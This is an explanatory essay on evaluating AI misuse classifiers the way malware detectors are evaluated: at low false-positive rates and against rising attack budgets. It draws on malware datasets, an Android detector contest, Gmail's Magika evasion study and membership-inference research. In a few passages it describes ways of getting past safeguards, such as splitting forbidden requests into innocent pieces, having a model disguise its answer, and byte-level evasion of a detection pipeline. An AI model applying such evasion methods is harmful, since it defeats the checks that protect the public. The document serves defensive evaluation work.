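# Judging AI misuse classifiers the way malware detectors are judged: low false-positive rates and rising attack budgets

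## The two kinds of detector and the measures used to judge them

A malware detector is a program that separates harmful files from harmless ones, usually before anybody opens them. A misuse classifier picks out conversations with an AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, in which a user seems to be getting help with something the developer forbids, for instance making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Both score their input and act when the score is too high. Researchers have applied machine learning to malware since 1995, and it was clear from the start that detectors needed to raise very few false alarms. Misuse classifiers are much newer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare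 them across companies. The idea of borrowing the malware field's tests comes from this lack of a standard.

### From input to decision

Most research on malware detectors concerns static analysis, which means examining a file without running it. The detector first converts the file to a list of numbers describing features such as its header, the outside functions it calls and how often each byte value occurs. EMBER, a public dataset on Windows programs, uses 2,381 such numbers per file. A trained model turns the list into one score, often between 0 and 1, and the detector flags the file if the score exceeds a threshold the operator has set. A flagged file typically goes into quarantine or to a human analyst.

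A misuse classifier takes text as input, which can be the user's message, the AI system's reply, or both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes such tools as system-level safeguards, which filter a model's inputs and outputs without altering the model. Training a model to refuse is a separate, model-level safeguard, and developers often use both. A written policy sets out what the classifier should catch. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude, the company's model, should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising Schedule 1 chemicals, a treaty category that covers chemical-weapon agents.

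Above the threshold, the classifier may block the reply, escalate the conversation to a slower and more accurate classifier or to a person, or report the user to the developer's staff. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers the request instead.

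An evaluator also has to say whether an "item" is a message, a conversation or an account. A file is a single item, but a conversation can run for days and one user can hold hundreds of them. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI concluded that building a biological weapon with AI help would take weeks or months of sustained use, so it concentrated on detecting prolonged malicious use rather than on blocking every dangerous question. The choice of item matters a good deal because false alarms add up across messages. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages should expect one false alarm, and has about a 63% chance of at least one if the errors are independent.

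### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Suppose a tester runs one detector at three thresholds over 100 harmful items and 10,000 harmless ones, all correctly labelled. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful items flagged (of 100) | Harmless items flagged (of 10,000) | Detection rate (TPR) | False-positive rate (FPR) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 1 | 70% | 0.01% | 98.6% |
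| Middle | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Low | 98 | 500 | 98% | 5% | 16.4% |

The true-positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Choosing a threshold sets both rates, and the resulting pair, such as a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, is the detector's operating point. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

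All three rows describe the same detector. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it catches 98% of harmful items or that it raises one false alarm in 10,000, but it can't do both at the same setting. A detection rate is therefore close to meaningless without an FPR. The same trade-off appears in AI. In *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), stricter settings on a language model's guard let fewer jailbreaks through (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) but produced more false positives.

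The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%. TPR and FPR do not depend on it, since each is calculated from only one of the two groups, but precision does. If there were one harmful item instead of 100 alongside the 10,000 harmless ones, the middle threshold would still flag ten harmless items, and precision would fall below 10%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUROC is a convenient summary but a poor measure for this purpose, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, tested neural networks and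 decision trees on 20 million files from the security company Sophos. Their AUROCs were close, at 99.8% for the neural networks and 98.4% for the trees. But with thresholds aimed at an FPR of 0.1%, the neural networks caught 94% of the malware and the trees caught 53%. With thresholds aimed at 0.001%, the neural networks caught 80% and the trees caught 10%.

An operator must choose the threshold on old data to meet a target FPR, but the rate on new data, called the realised FPR, can differ. The trees in that experiment had a target of 0.1% and a realised rate of 0.149%, so they raised about 50% more false alarms than planned.

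These ratios also assume that the labels are correct, and conversations are harder to label than files. A program that encrypts a disk for ransom is malware whoever receives it, but a question about toxins may come from a poisoner or a pharmacologist. As an example of legitimate toxin research, Anthropic cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of test prompts with a middle category for such cases, made up of 149 prompts on dual-use research that a model should refuse for the general public and answer for verified researchers. Flagging one of those prompts is a hit or a false alarm depending on who typed it. The FPR of a misuse classifier therefore depends on the policy and the population of users, and two companies with different policies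 can report different rates for identical behaviour.

### A shared predicament

Even so, harmful items are rare in both fields. Nguyen and colleagues cite a ratio of about 80 benign files to each malicious one on a typical network. For AI, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes running a classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on live Claude traffic for a month without acting on its decisions. The classifier flagged 0.05% of queries. Unless it missed more than half of the harmful queries in this domain, they made up at most about one query in a thousand, a much smaller share than malware's.

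Harmless users are numerous, and they suffer most of the consequences of errors. In a security team, false alarms take up analysts' time and interrupt other people's work. Nguyen and colleagues report that incident-response teams often find more than half of their alerts to be false, and call this the main problem with the teams' tools. AI developers have learned from their customers that wrongly blocking requests also causes problems. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

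Attackers adapt to detectors. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used automatic tools to alter tens of thousands of real malware files, and between 92% and 98% of the altered files got past a standard classifier trained on EMBER. That classifier had no special defences, so the figure doesn't predict how a commercial product would perform, but it shows that a detection rate on unaltered malware can be a poor guide to performance on altered malware. People who attack AI systems split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer. Anthropic adds that capable actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, which depends more on the ambiguity of the subject than on any flaw in the classifier.

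### Three demands

Out of this situation the malware field has drawn a style of evaluation that one can break into three demands:

1. Report the detection rate at a fixed, low FPR.
2. Report how it falls as the attack budget grows, the budget being whatever limits the attacker: bytes changed, queries sent, accounts, hours, money.
3. Do both on data as large and as varied as real use.

Many tests satisfy one of these and fail the others. The problems that arise when one is missing show most clearly what it contributes.

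If the FPR is allowed to rise, a detector can easily be made to look resistant to attack, even by accident. A detector that flags everything catches all malware at every attack budget. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes two earlier attempts to harden malware classifiers by training them on attacks, one of which raised the FPR to as high as 85% and the other to 67%. An office would not keep a scanner that rejected most of its harmless documents, however well it resisted attacks.

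Without the attack budget, the same detector could be described as either robust or broken. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Google researchers studied Gmail's malware pipeline, in which a model called Magika identifies each file's type and routes it to a specialised detector. They found that changing 13 bytes of a malware file fooled Magika 90% of the time. After they added a defence, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Attacks worked both before and after the defence, so the improvement is visible only because the researchers counted bytes.

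Measuring a low FPR accurately takes a large test set. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an estimate is unlikely to be accurate if the size of the test set times the target FPR is less than 100. A target of 0.1% therefore needs 100,000 items, ten times as many as in the table above. A target of 0.001% needs ten million, which is more than their own Sophos test set held. About 12 of that set's 2.8 million harmless files crossed the neural networks' strictest threshold. AI benchmarks are often far smaller. SecureBio's set has 144 benign prompts, so a single false alarm amounts to 0.7%. It can reveal that a model refuses biology prompts indiscriminately, but the set is too small to distinguish an FPR of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

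The variety of a test set matters as well as its size. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested an AI guard on seven public sets of harmless prompts. With one of the underlying models, the average FPR was 1.2%, but the rate was zero on programming and school mathematics and 5.3% on a set of general instructions. The average therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and real traffic is unlikely to resemble an equal mix of the seven sets.

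Few malware papers address all three demands at once. Doan, Yang and colleagues (2023) do so in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*. They trained detectors on the Sophos corpus, plotted ROC curves down into the low-FPR range, and then attacked the detectors with rising budgets, where the budget caps how far the attacker may shift any one of the 2,381 numbers that describe a file. Their best detector scored 95.5% with no attack, 90.5% at a budget of 0.05, 62.9% at 0.1 and 23.1% at 0.3. A conventional neural network, also trained on attacks, scored almost the same with no attack, at 95.4%, but only 47.7% at a budget of 0.1.

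Even here, the ROC curves cover only unaltered malware, and the table of results by budget states no FPR, so readers can't tell from either how much altered malware the better detector would catch while flagging one harmless file in a thousand. In places, the malware field's own papers only partly meet its ideal, and anyone who presents the field as a model for AI should say so.

### Borrowing the format without the numbers

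AI developers often announce changes to their classifiers as relative changes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that its biology safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, and that users of its coding tool can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. An 85% drop could take the FPR from 10% to 1.5% or from 0.1% to 0.015%, and the announcement gives no detection rate before or after the change. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives guidance in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which lays out five steps, from stating what the safeguards must achieve to deciding whether the evidence is sufficient, but its outline sets no limit on false positives. GovAI goes further and asks for FPRs on benign prompts and standard reporting of how easily attackers get through.

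Whether the three demands should govern how developers and outside evaluators test and compare misuse classifiers involves two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether to adopt the reporting format, which requires stating the FPR, showing detection against attack budget, and using realistic data. The other is whether to adopt the particular numbers and attack models that malware researchers have used in that format.

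Production malware detectors usually work at an FPR of 0.1% or lower, and *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tuned its detector to 0.1% for vetting new packages on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. But published limits range from 0.1% down to 0.00002%, and Nguyen and colleagues say the field has no agreed threshold. The choice of limit depends on how much harm false alarms and misses would do. Sending a harmless question to a somewhat weaker model probably does less harm than quarantining a file that a hospital needs, and missing a request for help with a pathogen could be far worse than missing a piece of adware.

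The attack models are even harder to apply to AI misuse classifiers. Changed bytes are a sensible measure of an attacker's budget when the attacker must keep a program working while altering as little of it as possible, but rewording a request can change nearly every byte with almost no effort. Doan and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters and training data. Most people who try to jailbreak a commercial AI system can only send messages and read the replies, so queries and hours are more natural units for their budgets.

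The same reporting format can be used when the false-positive rate is high. Anthropic accepted a high rate of false positives on biology when it launched Fable 5 because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and that may well have been the right decision. Somebody who agrees, and who thinks a limit of 0.1% would have been absurd for that launch, can still ask the company to publish the false-positive rate it chose and the detection rate it achieved at that rate.

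## How malware detectors are tested

Most of the work in testing a malware detector comes before anyone runs it. Researchers collect files, decide which ones are malware and set some aside for the test. Then they train the detector, choose a threshold and count hits and false alarms. Some also alter the malware and count again. Each of these choices can change the final percentage, sometimes by more than the difference between a good detector and a mediocre one.

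### Collecting the files

For a long time, the main obstacle to testing malware detectors was a lack of data. Security companies hold plenty of malware but rarely share it, and researchers elsewhere often tested on small collections that nobody else could obtain. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) introduced a public dataset of nearly 20 million Windows programs, which the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released together. This is the Sophos corpus that Nguyen and colleagues, and later Doan and colleagues, used.

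SOREL-20M was made so large partly to measure low FPRs. EMBER has 200,000 test files, and in its 2018 edition half of them are harmless, so a detector with an FPR of 0.001% would raise one false alarm on average. On SOREL-20M's 2.8 million harmless test files, it would raise about 28. Harang and Rudd report that, in their work at Sophos, three to four million files are enough to rank competing models consistently and measure them at low FPRs. They also trained each of their two baseline models five times from different random starting points and plotted the spread of results, so that readers could see how much of a difference between models might be due to chance.

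The corpus includes almost ten million malware files, disarmed so that they can't run, but leaves out the harmless programs because of possible intellectual property claims. For those, it provides only the numbers that describe each file. A researcher who invents a new way of reading files can therefore measure how much of the malware it catches, but not its FPR on the same harmless programs. An AI developer would have a similar problem, because its users' conversations are private and it could hardly publish them as a benchmark.

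Testers also split the files by date. In SOREL-20M, the suggested training period runs from January 2017 to late November 2018, the next six weeks or so are for tuning, and the test uses files that first appeared between 12 January and 10 April 2019. A random split would let the detector train on programs newer than the ones in the test. Because malware changes over time, this would give the detector an advantage it never has in use.

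### Deciding what counts as malware

Nobody can inspect millions of files by hand, so researchers use existing antivirus products to label them. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, built a dataset of 3.2 million files from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 such products. They collected files between September 2023 and December 2024 and looked up each one again at least 90 days after its first submission, so that the products could be updated to detect new malware. A file counted as harmless if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after submission, and as malicious if at least five products did. The five had to be independent because some vendors license each other's scanning engines or share data.

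Joyce and colleagues discarded everything that fell between these two definitions. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier. The harmless half of the dataset contains only programs that about 70 products agree on. A new detector is likely to raise a false alarm on an unusual but legitimate program, such as a remote-administration tool that two or three products flag, but such programs are left out of the FPR calculation. A tester of misuse classifiers who dropped every ambiguous conversation would likewise leave out many of the cases the classifier is meant to judge.

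The dataset covers six file formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. Its first 52 weeks are for training and its last 12 for testing. The test set holds 606,000 files, and its 303,000 harmless ones are enough to measure an FPR of 0.1%, which would produce about 303 false alarms. But only 6,000 of the harmless files are PDFs and only 3,000 are Linux programs, so the same rate would produce about six false alarms on PDFs and three on Linux programs. The overall FPR is therefore of little use for judging whether a detector is tolerable for an office that mostly exchanges PDFs.

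The malicious half is uneven as well. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 malware families, or groups of related programs, and 12 of them account for 34% of the malicious files. A detector can therefore score well by recognising just those 12. To let others check for this, they picked out 2,709 test files from 75 families absent from the training set. They had already removed near-duplicates within each week so that a detector wouldn't get repeated credit for detecting nearly identical files.

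The most unusual part of EMBER2024 is its challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first but enough products later recognised. These files got past real defences in the wild, which may not be true of malware that researchers alter in a laboratory. They come from the entire 64 weeks, so some are no newer than the training data, but none appears in the training or test sets.

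All the files in the challenge set are malicious, so it yields a detection rate but no FPR. A tester has to set the threshold using harmless files from elsewhere in the dataset and then apply it to the challenge set. The set also has no attack budget. Some of its files may have escaped detection because attackers worked for months to hide them, and others because they were new and no vendor had yet seen anything similar. Testers can therefore measure how well a detector detects evasive malware, but not how its performance would change if attackers doubled their effort.

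### Altering the malware by measured amounts

To draw a curve against effort, researchers have to alter the malware themselves. Doan and colleagues, for example, compared two detectors that share a basic design. One is an ordinary neural network. The other is a Bayesian neural network, which in practice means several versions of the network that vote and are trained to differ from one another. The researchers hoped that an alteration that fooled one version would fail against the rest. Training for both detectors included altered malware.

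A program takes the numbers that describe a real malware file and, over a number of steps, nudges them in whatever direction lowers the detector's score. The budget is an L-infinity limit, so at 0.1 all 2,381 numbers may move at once, but none by more than 0.1. The attack doesn't establish whether a working program could have the resulting numbers.

The full results, in percent, were as follows.

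| Test data and detector | No attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOREL-20M, ordinary network | 95.38 | 93.31 | 89.92 | 47.74 | 17.34 | 13.3 |
| SOREL-20M, Bayesian network | 95.52 | 94.20 | 90.53 | 62.86 | 25.42 | 23.10 |
| EMBER, ordinary network | 86.88 | 82.44 | 79.48 | 64.00 | 51.32 | 42.77 |
| EMBER, Bayesian network | 89.17 | 86.73 | 84.79 | 78.03 | 63.06 | 52.63 |

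On SOREL-20M, a test at a single small attack budget would have missed the 15-point gap that appears at 0.1. Doan's (2022) doctoral thesis, which describes the same experiments at greater length, gives the training budget as 0.03. Both detectors held up at 0.05, slightly above the training budget, but their performance fell steeply at larger budgets.

Test results depend about as much on the dataset as on the detector. Both networks do worse on EMBER than on SOREL-20M when there is no attack, but better at attack budgets of 0.1 and above. At a budget of 0.3, the Bayesian network misses more than three-quarters of heavily altered malware on SOREL-20M and slightly under half on EMBER.

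The attack method also affects the score. Doan and colleagues also ran a quicker attack with the same budgets against a larger version of their Bayesian detector. At a budget of 0.3, the detector scored 92.2% against the quick attack and 30.8% against the repeated one. A budget only limits what an attacker may do, and a weak attack may achieve little within it. A score that barely falls as the budget rises may therefore reflect a strong detector or a weak attack.

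Readers can't work out the missing FPR from the detection rule either. Doan and colleagues treat a file as detected when its score is at least 0.5, but don't say how many harmless files score that high. The two detectors score almost the same without attack, which makes a large difference in their FPRs less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The thesis doesn't settle the matter. It defines robustness as accuracy under attack, which would normally cover both harmful and harmless files. But about two-thirds of SOREL-20M's test files are harmless, so a detector that judged those correctly could not score as low as 23% overall, even if it missed all the malware. The figures must be detection rates on altered malware, as the description of the attack also suggests. Doan does report detection rates on SOREL-20M at an FPR of 1%, with 97.74% for an ordinary network and 97.95% for a Bayesian one, but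 only on unaltered malware and only for versions that were not trained on attacks.

Doan and colleagues also tested detectors on real altered programs rather than altered numbers. They modified 7,137 malware files with the padding attack that won a 2019 evasion contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They also used 1,001 files that other researchers had produced with a stronger method. A detector based on decision trees caught 92.5% of the padded files but only 11.2% of the others. The Bayesian detector caught 99.9% of both. That is higher than its 95.5% on ordinary malware in SOREL-20M, which suggests that these files were easy for it. Both sets contain only malware, so this test doesn't measure false alarms.

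### A contest that joins the two demands

A 2025 contest closed this loophole by attacking only detectors that had an FPR of no more than 1% on a set of harmless apps. In *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues invited researchers to submit Android malware detectors. The contest was part of ELSA, a European research project on safe and secure AI.

Contestants trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The test used 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to mid-2022. The labels again came from VirusTotal, but the rule was stricter than EMBER2024's. An app needed at least ten detections to be labelled malicious, and the organisers excluded apps with one to nine.

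The first track describes each app by a list of 1,461,078 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a given permission or contains a given web address. The attacker may change 25, 50 or 100 of these features, subject to restrictions meant to keep the app working. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), which describes the winning detector, explains that entries were ranked by their detection rate at 100 changes. Ties would have been broken by the rate at 50 changes, then at 25, then with no attack, and finally by the lower FPR. In the second track, the attacker edits the app file itself and knows nothing about the detector.

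The table gives FPRs and detection rates in percent. DREBIN is a well-known Android detector from 2014 that adds up a weight for each feature. SecSVM is a variant that spreads the weight more evenly, so changing a few features affects the result less. The organisers supplied both as reference points. DeepTrust's makers ran the second-track test themselves, and it was not an official entrant on that track.

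| Detector | FPR | No attack | 25 features | 50 features | 100 features | App file edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| SecSVM | 0.44 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | 0.40 | 59.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| DREBIN | 0.36 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

DREBIN would have come second on ordinary malware, with 77.3%. With 25 of nearly one and a half million features changed, it caught six of the 1,250 malicious apps, and with 100 changed it caught none. At 100 changes, SecSVM caught 68 and the winner, DeepTrust, caught 249, which means DeepTrust still missed four out of five.

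The ranking also depends on the kind of attack. C-PCT was close to useless against an attacker who could change 100 features, but had the best result of any official entry when the attacker edited files blindly. The first track assumes an attacker who knows which features the detector uses and can query it without limit. Few criminals have that much knowledge and access, though a determined one might get close. A buyer who expected mostly careless attackers could reasonably rank these detectors differently from the contest.

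The FPR limit can rule out a detector that catches more malware. A component of DeepTrust, tested alone, caught 47.0% of malware at 25 changes, compared with 43.3% for the complete system. But its FPR was 1.7%, or 85 false alarms on the 5,000 harmless apps, so the rules would have disqualified it.

The 1% limit is still loose. DeepTrust, the winner, raised 49 false alarms on 5,000 harmless apps, where the rules allowed 50. Its developers had adjusted its settings by hand to stay under the limit, and entrants could check their FPR before submitting because the organisers gave them the harmless test apps in advance. With only 49 errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.3%. The test is too small to show whether DeepTrust meets the 1% limit, let alone the 0.1% that production detectors usually aim for, which would allow five false alarms in 5,000 harmless apps.

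Detectors can also have different false-positive rates under the same cap. DeepTrust raised nearly as many false alarms as the cap allowed, while SecSVM raised 22. A lower threshold would have raised SecSVM's detection rates somewhat. An increase from 5.4% to 19.9% seems unlikely, but the published results aren't enough to rule it out.

The same difficulty affects the experiments that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used to explain why their system works, where they relaxed the 1% limit. A plain neural network caught 15.3% of malware at 25 changes with an FPR of 0.38%, and a version trained on attacks caught 37.7% with an FPR of 1.56%. The training very probably helped, but the second network also raised about four times as many false alarms, and these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from accepting more of them.

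At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are false depends on how common malicious apps are. Suppose there were 80 harmless apps for each malicious one, the ratio that Nguyen and colleagues cite for files on a network. Without an attack, about half of DeepTrust's alarms would be false. If every malicious app had 100 features changed, about 80% would be. The number of false alarms would stay the same, but the detector would catch fewer malicious apps, so its alarms would be less useful to the analyst who reads them.

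These organisers came closer than most to combining the two demands, but they set no FPR limit in the contest's third track, which tested how detectors age.

### From one model to a whole pipeline

All of these tests concern a single model that receives every file, but real systems usually have several stages. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes three in Gmail: a fast check for known malware, then the file-type router Magika, then a slower specialised scanner. Gmail uses the router because running every advanced scanner on every attachment would be too expensive. But the router also gives attackers a way round the scanners, because if Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file goes to a scanner poorly suited to catching it.

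Separate tests of the components could easily miss this. The PDF scanner might have an excellent detection rate but never receive the attacker's PDF. Magika isn't a malware detector, and its developers had said they did not design it to withstand attacks.

The Google researchers first assumed an attacker with a complete copy of the model. That was realistic, because Google had released Magika as open-source software and Gmail was running the same version. Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of a file, so an attacker has little to alter. Changing five bytes fooled the model 90% of the time when the altered files didn't have to work. Reaching the same rate with files that remained valid took 13 bytes across seven common formats. Requiring valid files more than doubled the attack budget, so a test without that requirement would have made the attack look easier than it is.

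The 20% success rate with 50 bytes against the defended model is for an attacker who had no copy of it. By then Gmail's version of Magika was different from the public one, so the attacker had to train substitute models and hope that whatever fooled them would also fool Gmail's. The researchers gave this attacker 512 substitutes. Comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the defence, because the attacker lost the copy of the model at the same time as the defence went in.

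Some of the gain came just from denying attackers access to the real model. When the researchers retrained Magika from a different random start and kept the result private, an attacker with one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with about 90% for an attacker who had the real model. The advantage shrank as the attacker trained more substitutes, so the researchers built a stronger defense. They acknowledge that an attacker with full access could still beat the defended version.

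They also considered training the model on altered files, as Doan and colleagues had done, but decided against it. Training against changes of up to ten bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded almost every time. Here, accuracy at naming file types replaces the FPR used in the other tests as the measure of how much a stricter defence harms ordinary users. The study doesn't report how many harmless attachments Gmail blocks, before or after, so its curves show the attack budget but only an indirect measure of the harm to users.

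The researchers then tested the full attack. With Gmail's permission, they sent one altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. Besides fooling Magika, they had to start from a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't already detect and get round Gmail's separate rules about file names, which can block an attachment or determine which scanner checks it before Magika is used. The file also had to open on the recipient's computer, which it did on one version of Linux.

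The 90% is therefore the share of files that Magika misidentifies, and the share of malware that would reach an inbox is presumably lower. The attack on the complete pipeline was tried only once and succeeded, so there is no success rate for it. The trial still confirmed that an error in a component with no security role could let malware through, and it revealed obstacles that nobody would have found by testing Magika alone.

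AI safeguards have stages too, such as a classifier that takes little compute and passes suspicious messages to a better one. An outsider who knows the first classifier's detection rate can work out how often harmful messages get past that stage, but not how often users end up with harmful help. Finding that out would take tests of both the individual stages and the whole system, and the whole-system tests would have to cover many cases to produce a rate.

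### How uniform the practice is

Malware researchers agree on much of the testing procedure. SOREL-20M, EMBER2024 and the Android contest all test on files newer than the training data and count errors on harmless and malicious files separately. EMBER2024 and the Android contest label files using the verdicts of many antivirus products and leave out files on which those products disagree.

Researchers agree much less on how to test detectors under attack. Doan and colleagues limit how far each number may move, the Android contest limits how many features may change, and the Gmail study measures changes in bytes. The unit is unclear even within the contest. ELSA describes the limit on the second track as the size of the data the attacker adds to an app, while Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe it as 100 changed features. The two accounts also differ on whether the attacker in the first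 track knows the model itself or only its features and scores. A budget of 0.1 cannot be converted into features or bytes, so the published curves cannot show whether DeepTrust is more robust than Doan's Bayesian detector.

None of the three budgets includes the number of queries, although the contest's first track allows unlimited queries. Leaving them out may be fair for a detector that runs on the attacker's own computer, where trying again takes almost no effort. But an AI company can see repeated attempts and close the account, so a curve that ignored queries would leave out one of the company's main defences.

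An AI developer who wanted to adopt "the malware standard" would have to choose among several. The Android contest is the most useful model, mainly because a detector first has to show that it rarely flags harmless apps, and only then is it scored on how much it catches under attack. The contest's 1% false-positive limit and its set of 5,000 harmless apps are much easier to improve on than a test that didn't record false positives.

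## Choosing the false-positive limit

The Android contest capped false positives at 1%, and production malware detectors usually aim for 0.1% or lower. Neither limit necessarily suits AI systems. The right limit depends largely on how rare harmful conversations are, and the effect of that rarity is simple to calculate.

### Precision when harm is rare

Let p be the base rate. A share p × TPR of all traffic is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − p) × FPR is harmless and flagged. Precision is therefore:

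precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose an AI system handles a million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and its classifier catches nine of the ten. With a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.05%, it also flags about 500 harmless exchanges, so only 1.8% of its flags are correct. With an FPR of 1%, it flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, more than 1,100 for each harmful one it catches. For half of its flags to be correct, the FPR would have to be about 0.0009%.

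The base rate of ten in a million is an assumption, and precision depends heavily on it. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, the same classifier at an FPR of 0.05% would have a precision of 64%. A developer who doesn't know the base rate can't know the precision in advance, but can still measure the FPR and estimate the TPR.

### A precedent from privacy research

The AUROC doesn't help in choosing a limit, because it covers every threshold at once. The same problem arose in membership inference, the task of telling whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Researchers use it to measure how much private information a model leaks, and for years most of them reported average accuracy or the AUROC. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should report the TPR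 at an FPR of 0.1% or less. They noted that this was already typical in computer security, citing work on malware, spam and network intrusion.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks that guess whether a person's data was used to train a model. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes one person in a thousand and the second is useless. The first attack's AUROC is only about 51%.

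Overall accuracy can make an attack look like a greater privacy risk than it is at low false-positive rates. One real attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model makes only a small error on it. It was right 60% of the time on a test set split evenly between records that were in the training data and records that weren't. But at an FPR of 0.1% it found no training records, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

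The field adopted the recommendation within a few years. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on a new attack, describes focusing on low FPRs as the convention and treats the AUROC as supplementary. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks with AUROCs of about 0.81, one of which fails at low FPRs. So there is a precedent for borrowing the practice from security.

The precedent from membership inference is a good reason to measure detection at low FPRs, but it doesn't show that a misuse classifier should operate there. In membership inference, the attacker runs the detector. An attacker who misses most of the training records has still exposed the rest, so misses matter little and false alarms matter a lot. A company trying to prevent biological attacks is in nearly the reverse position, since identifying a few attackers with certainty does little good if the others get through.

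Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that a low FPR is insufficient even for judging privacy attacks, because it ignores the base rate. They ask for a precision of at least 95% when 10% of the candidate records are in the training data, which requires an FPR of about 0.5% at 90% detection. If ten exchanges in a million were harmful, the same precision and detection rate would require an FPR of about 0.00005%, or one false alarm in every two million exchanges.

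### When a miss costs far more than a false alarm

It is tempting to conclude that rare harm always calls for a very low FPR. But this leaves out the cost of each mistake. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost per item as:

expected cost = p × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Lowering the threshold moves the detector up its ROC curve, which adds both detections and false alarms. This is worth doing as long as the curve is steeper than:

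slope = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm / (p × cost of a miss)

In Provost and Fawcett's example, harmless items outnumber harmful ones five to one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best operating point is where the ROC curve has a slope of 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best point is where the slope is 1/5, which is at a higher FPR.

If one item in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the slope is about 100,000. The detector should then flag an item only if it is more likely to be harmful than not, which takes very strong evidence when harm is this rare. But if a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is about 1, because the severity of the harm offsets its rarity.

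Whether a slope of 1 means a high FPR depends on the detector. The table below applies the three thresholds of the invented detector in the first section to a million exchanges, ten of them harmful. It gives total losses, with one false alarm as the unit.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | If a miss costs 10,000 | If a miss costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 400 | 30,100 | 300,100 |
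| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 1,100 | 11,000 | 101,000 |
| Low | 98% | 5% | 50,020 | 52,000 | 70,000 |

Each threshold is the best in one column. The middle one, with an FPR of 0.1%, is the best of the three whenever a miss is as bad as 450 to about 61,000 false alarms, so a developer could choose it without a precise estimate of that ratio. Above that range, the low threshold is better, even though only about one in 5,000 of its flags is correct.

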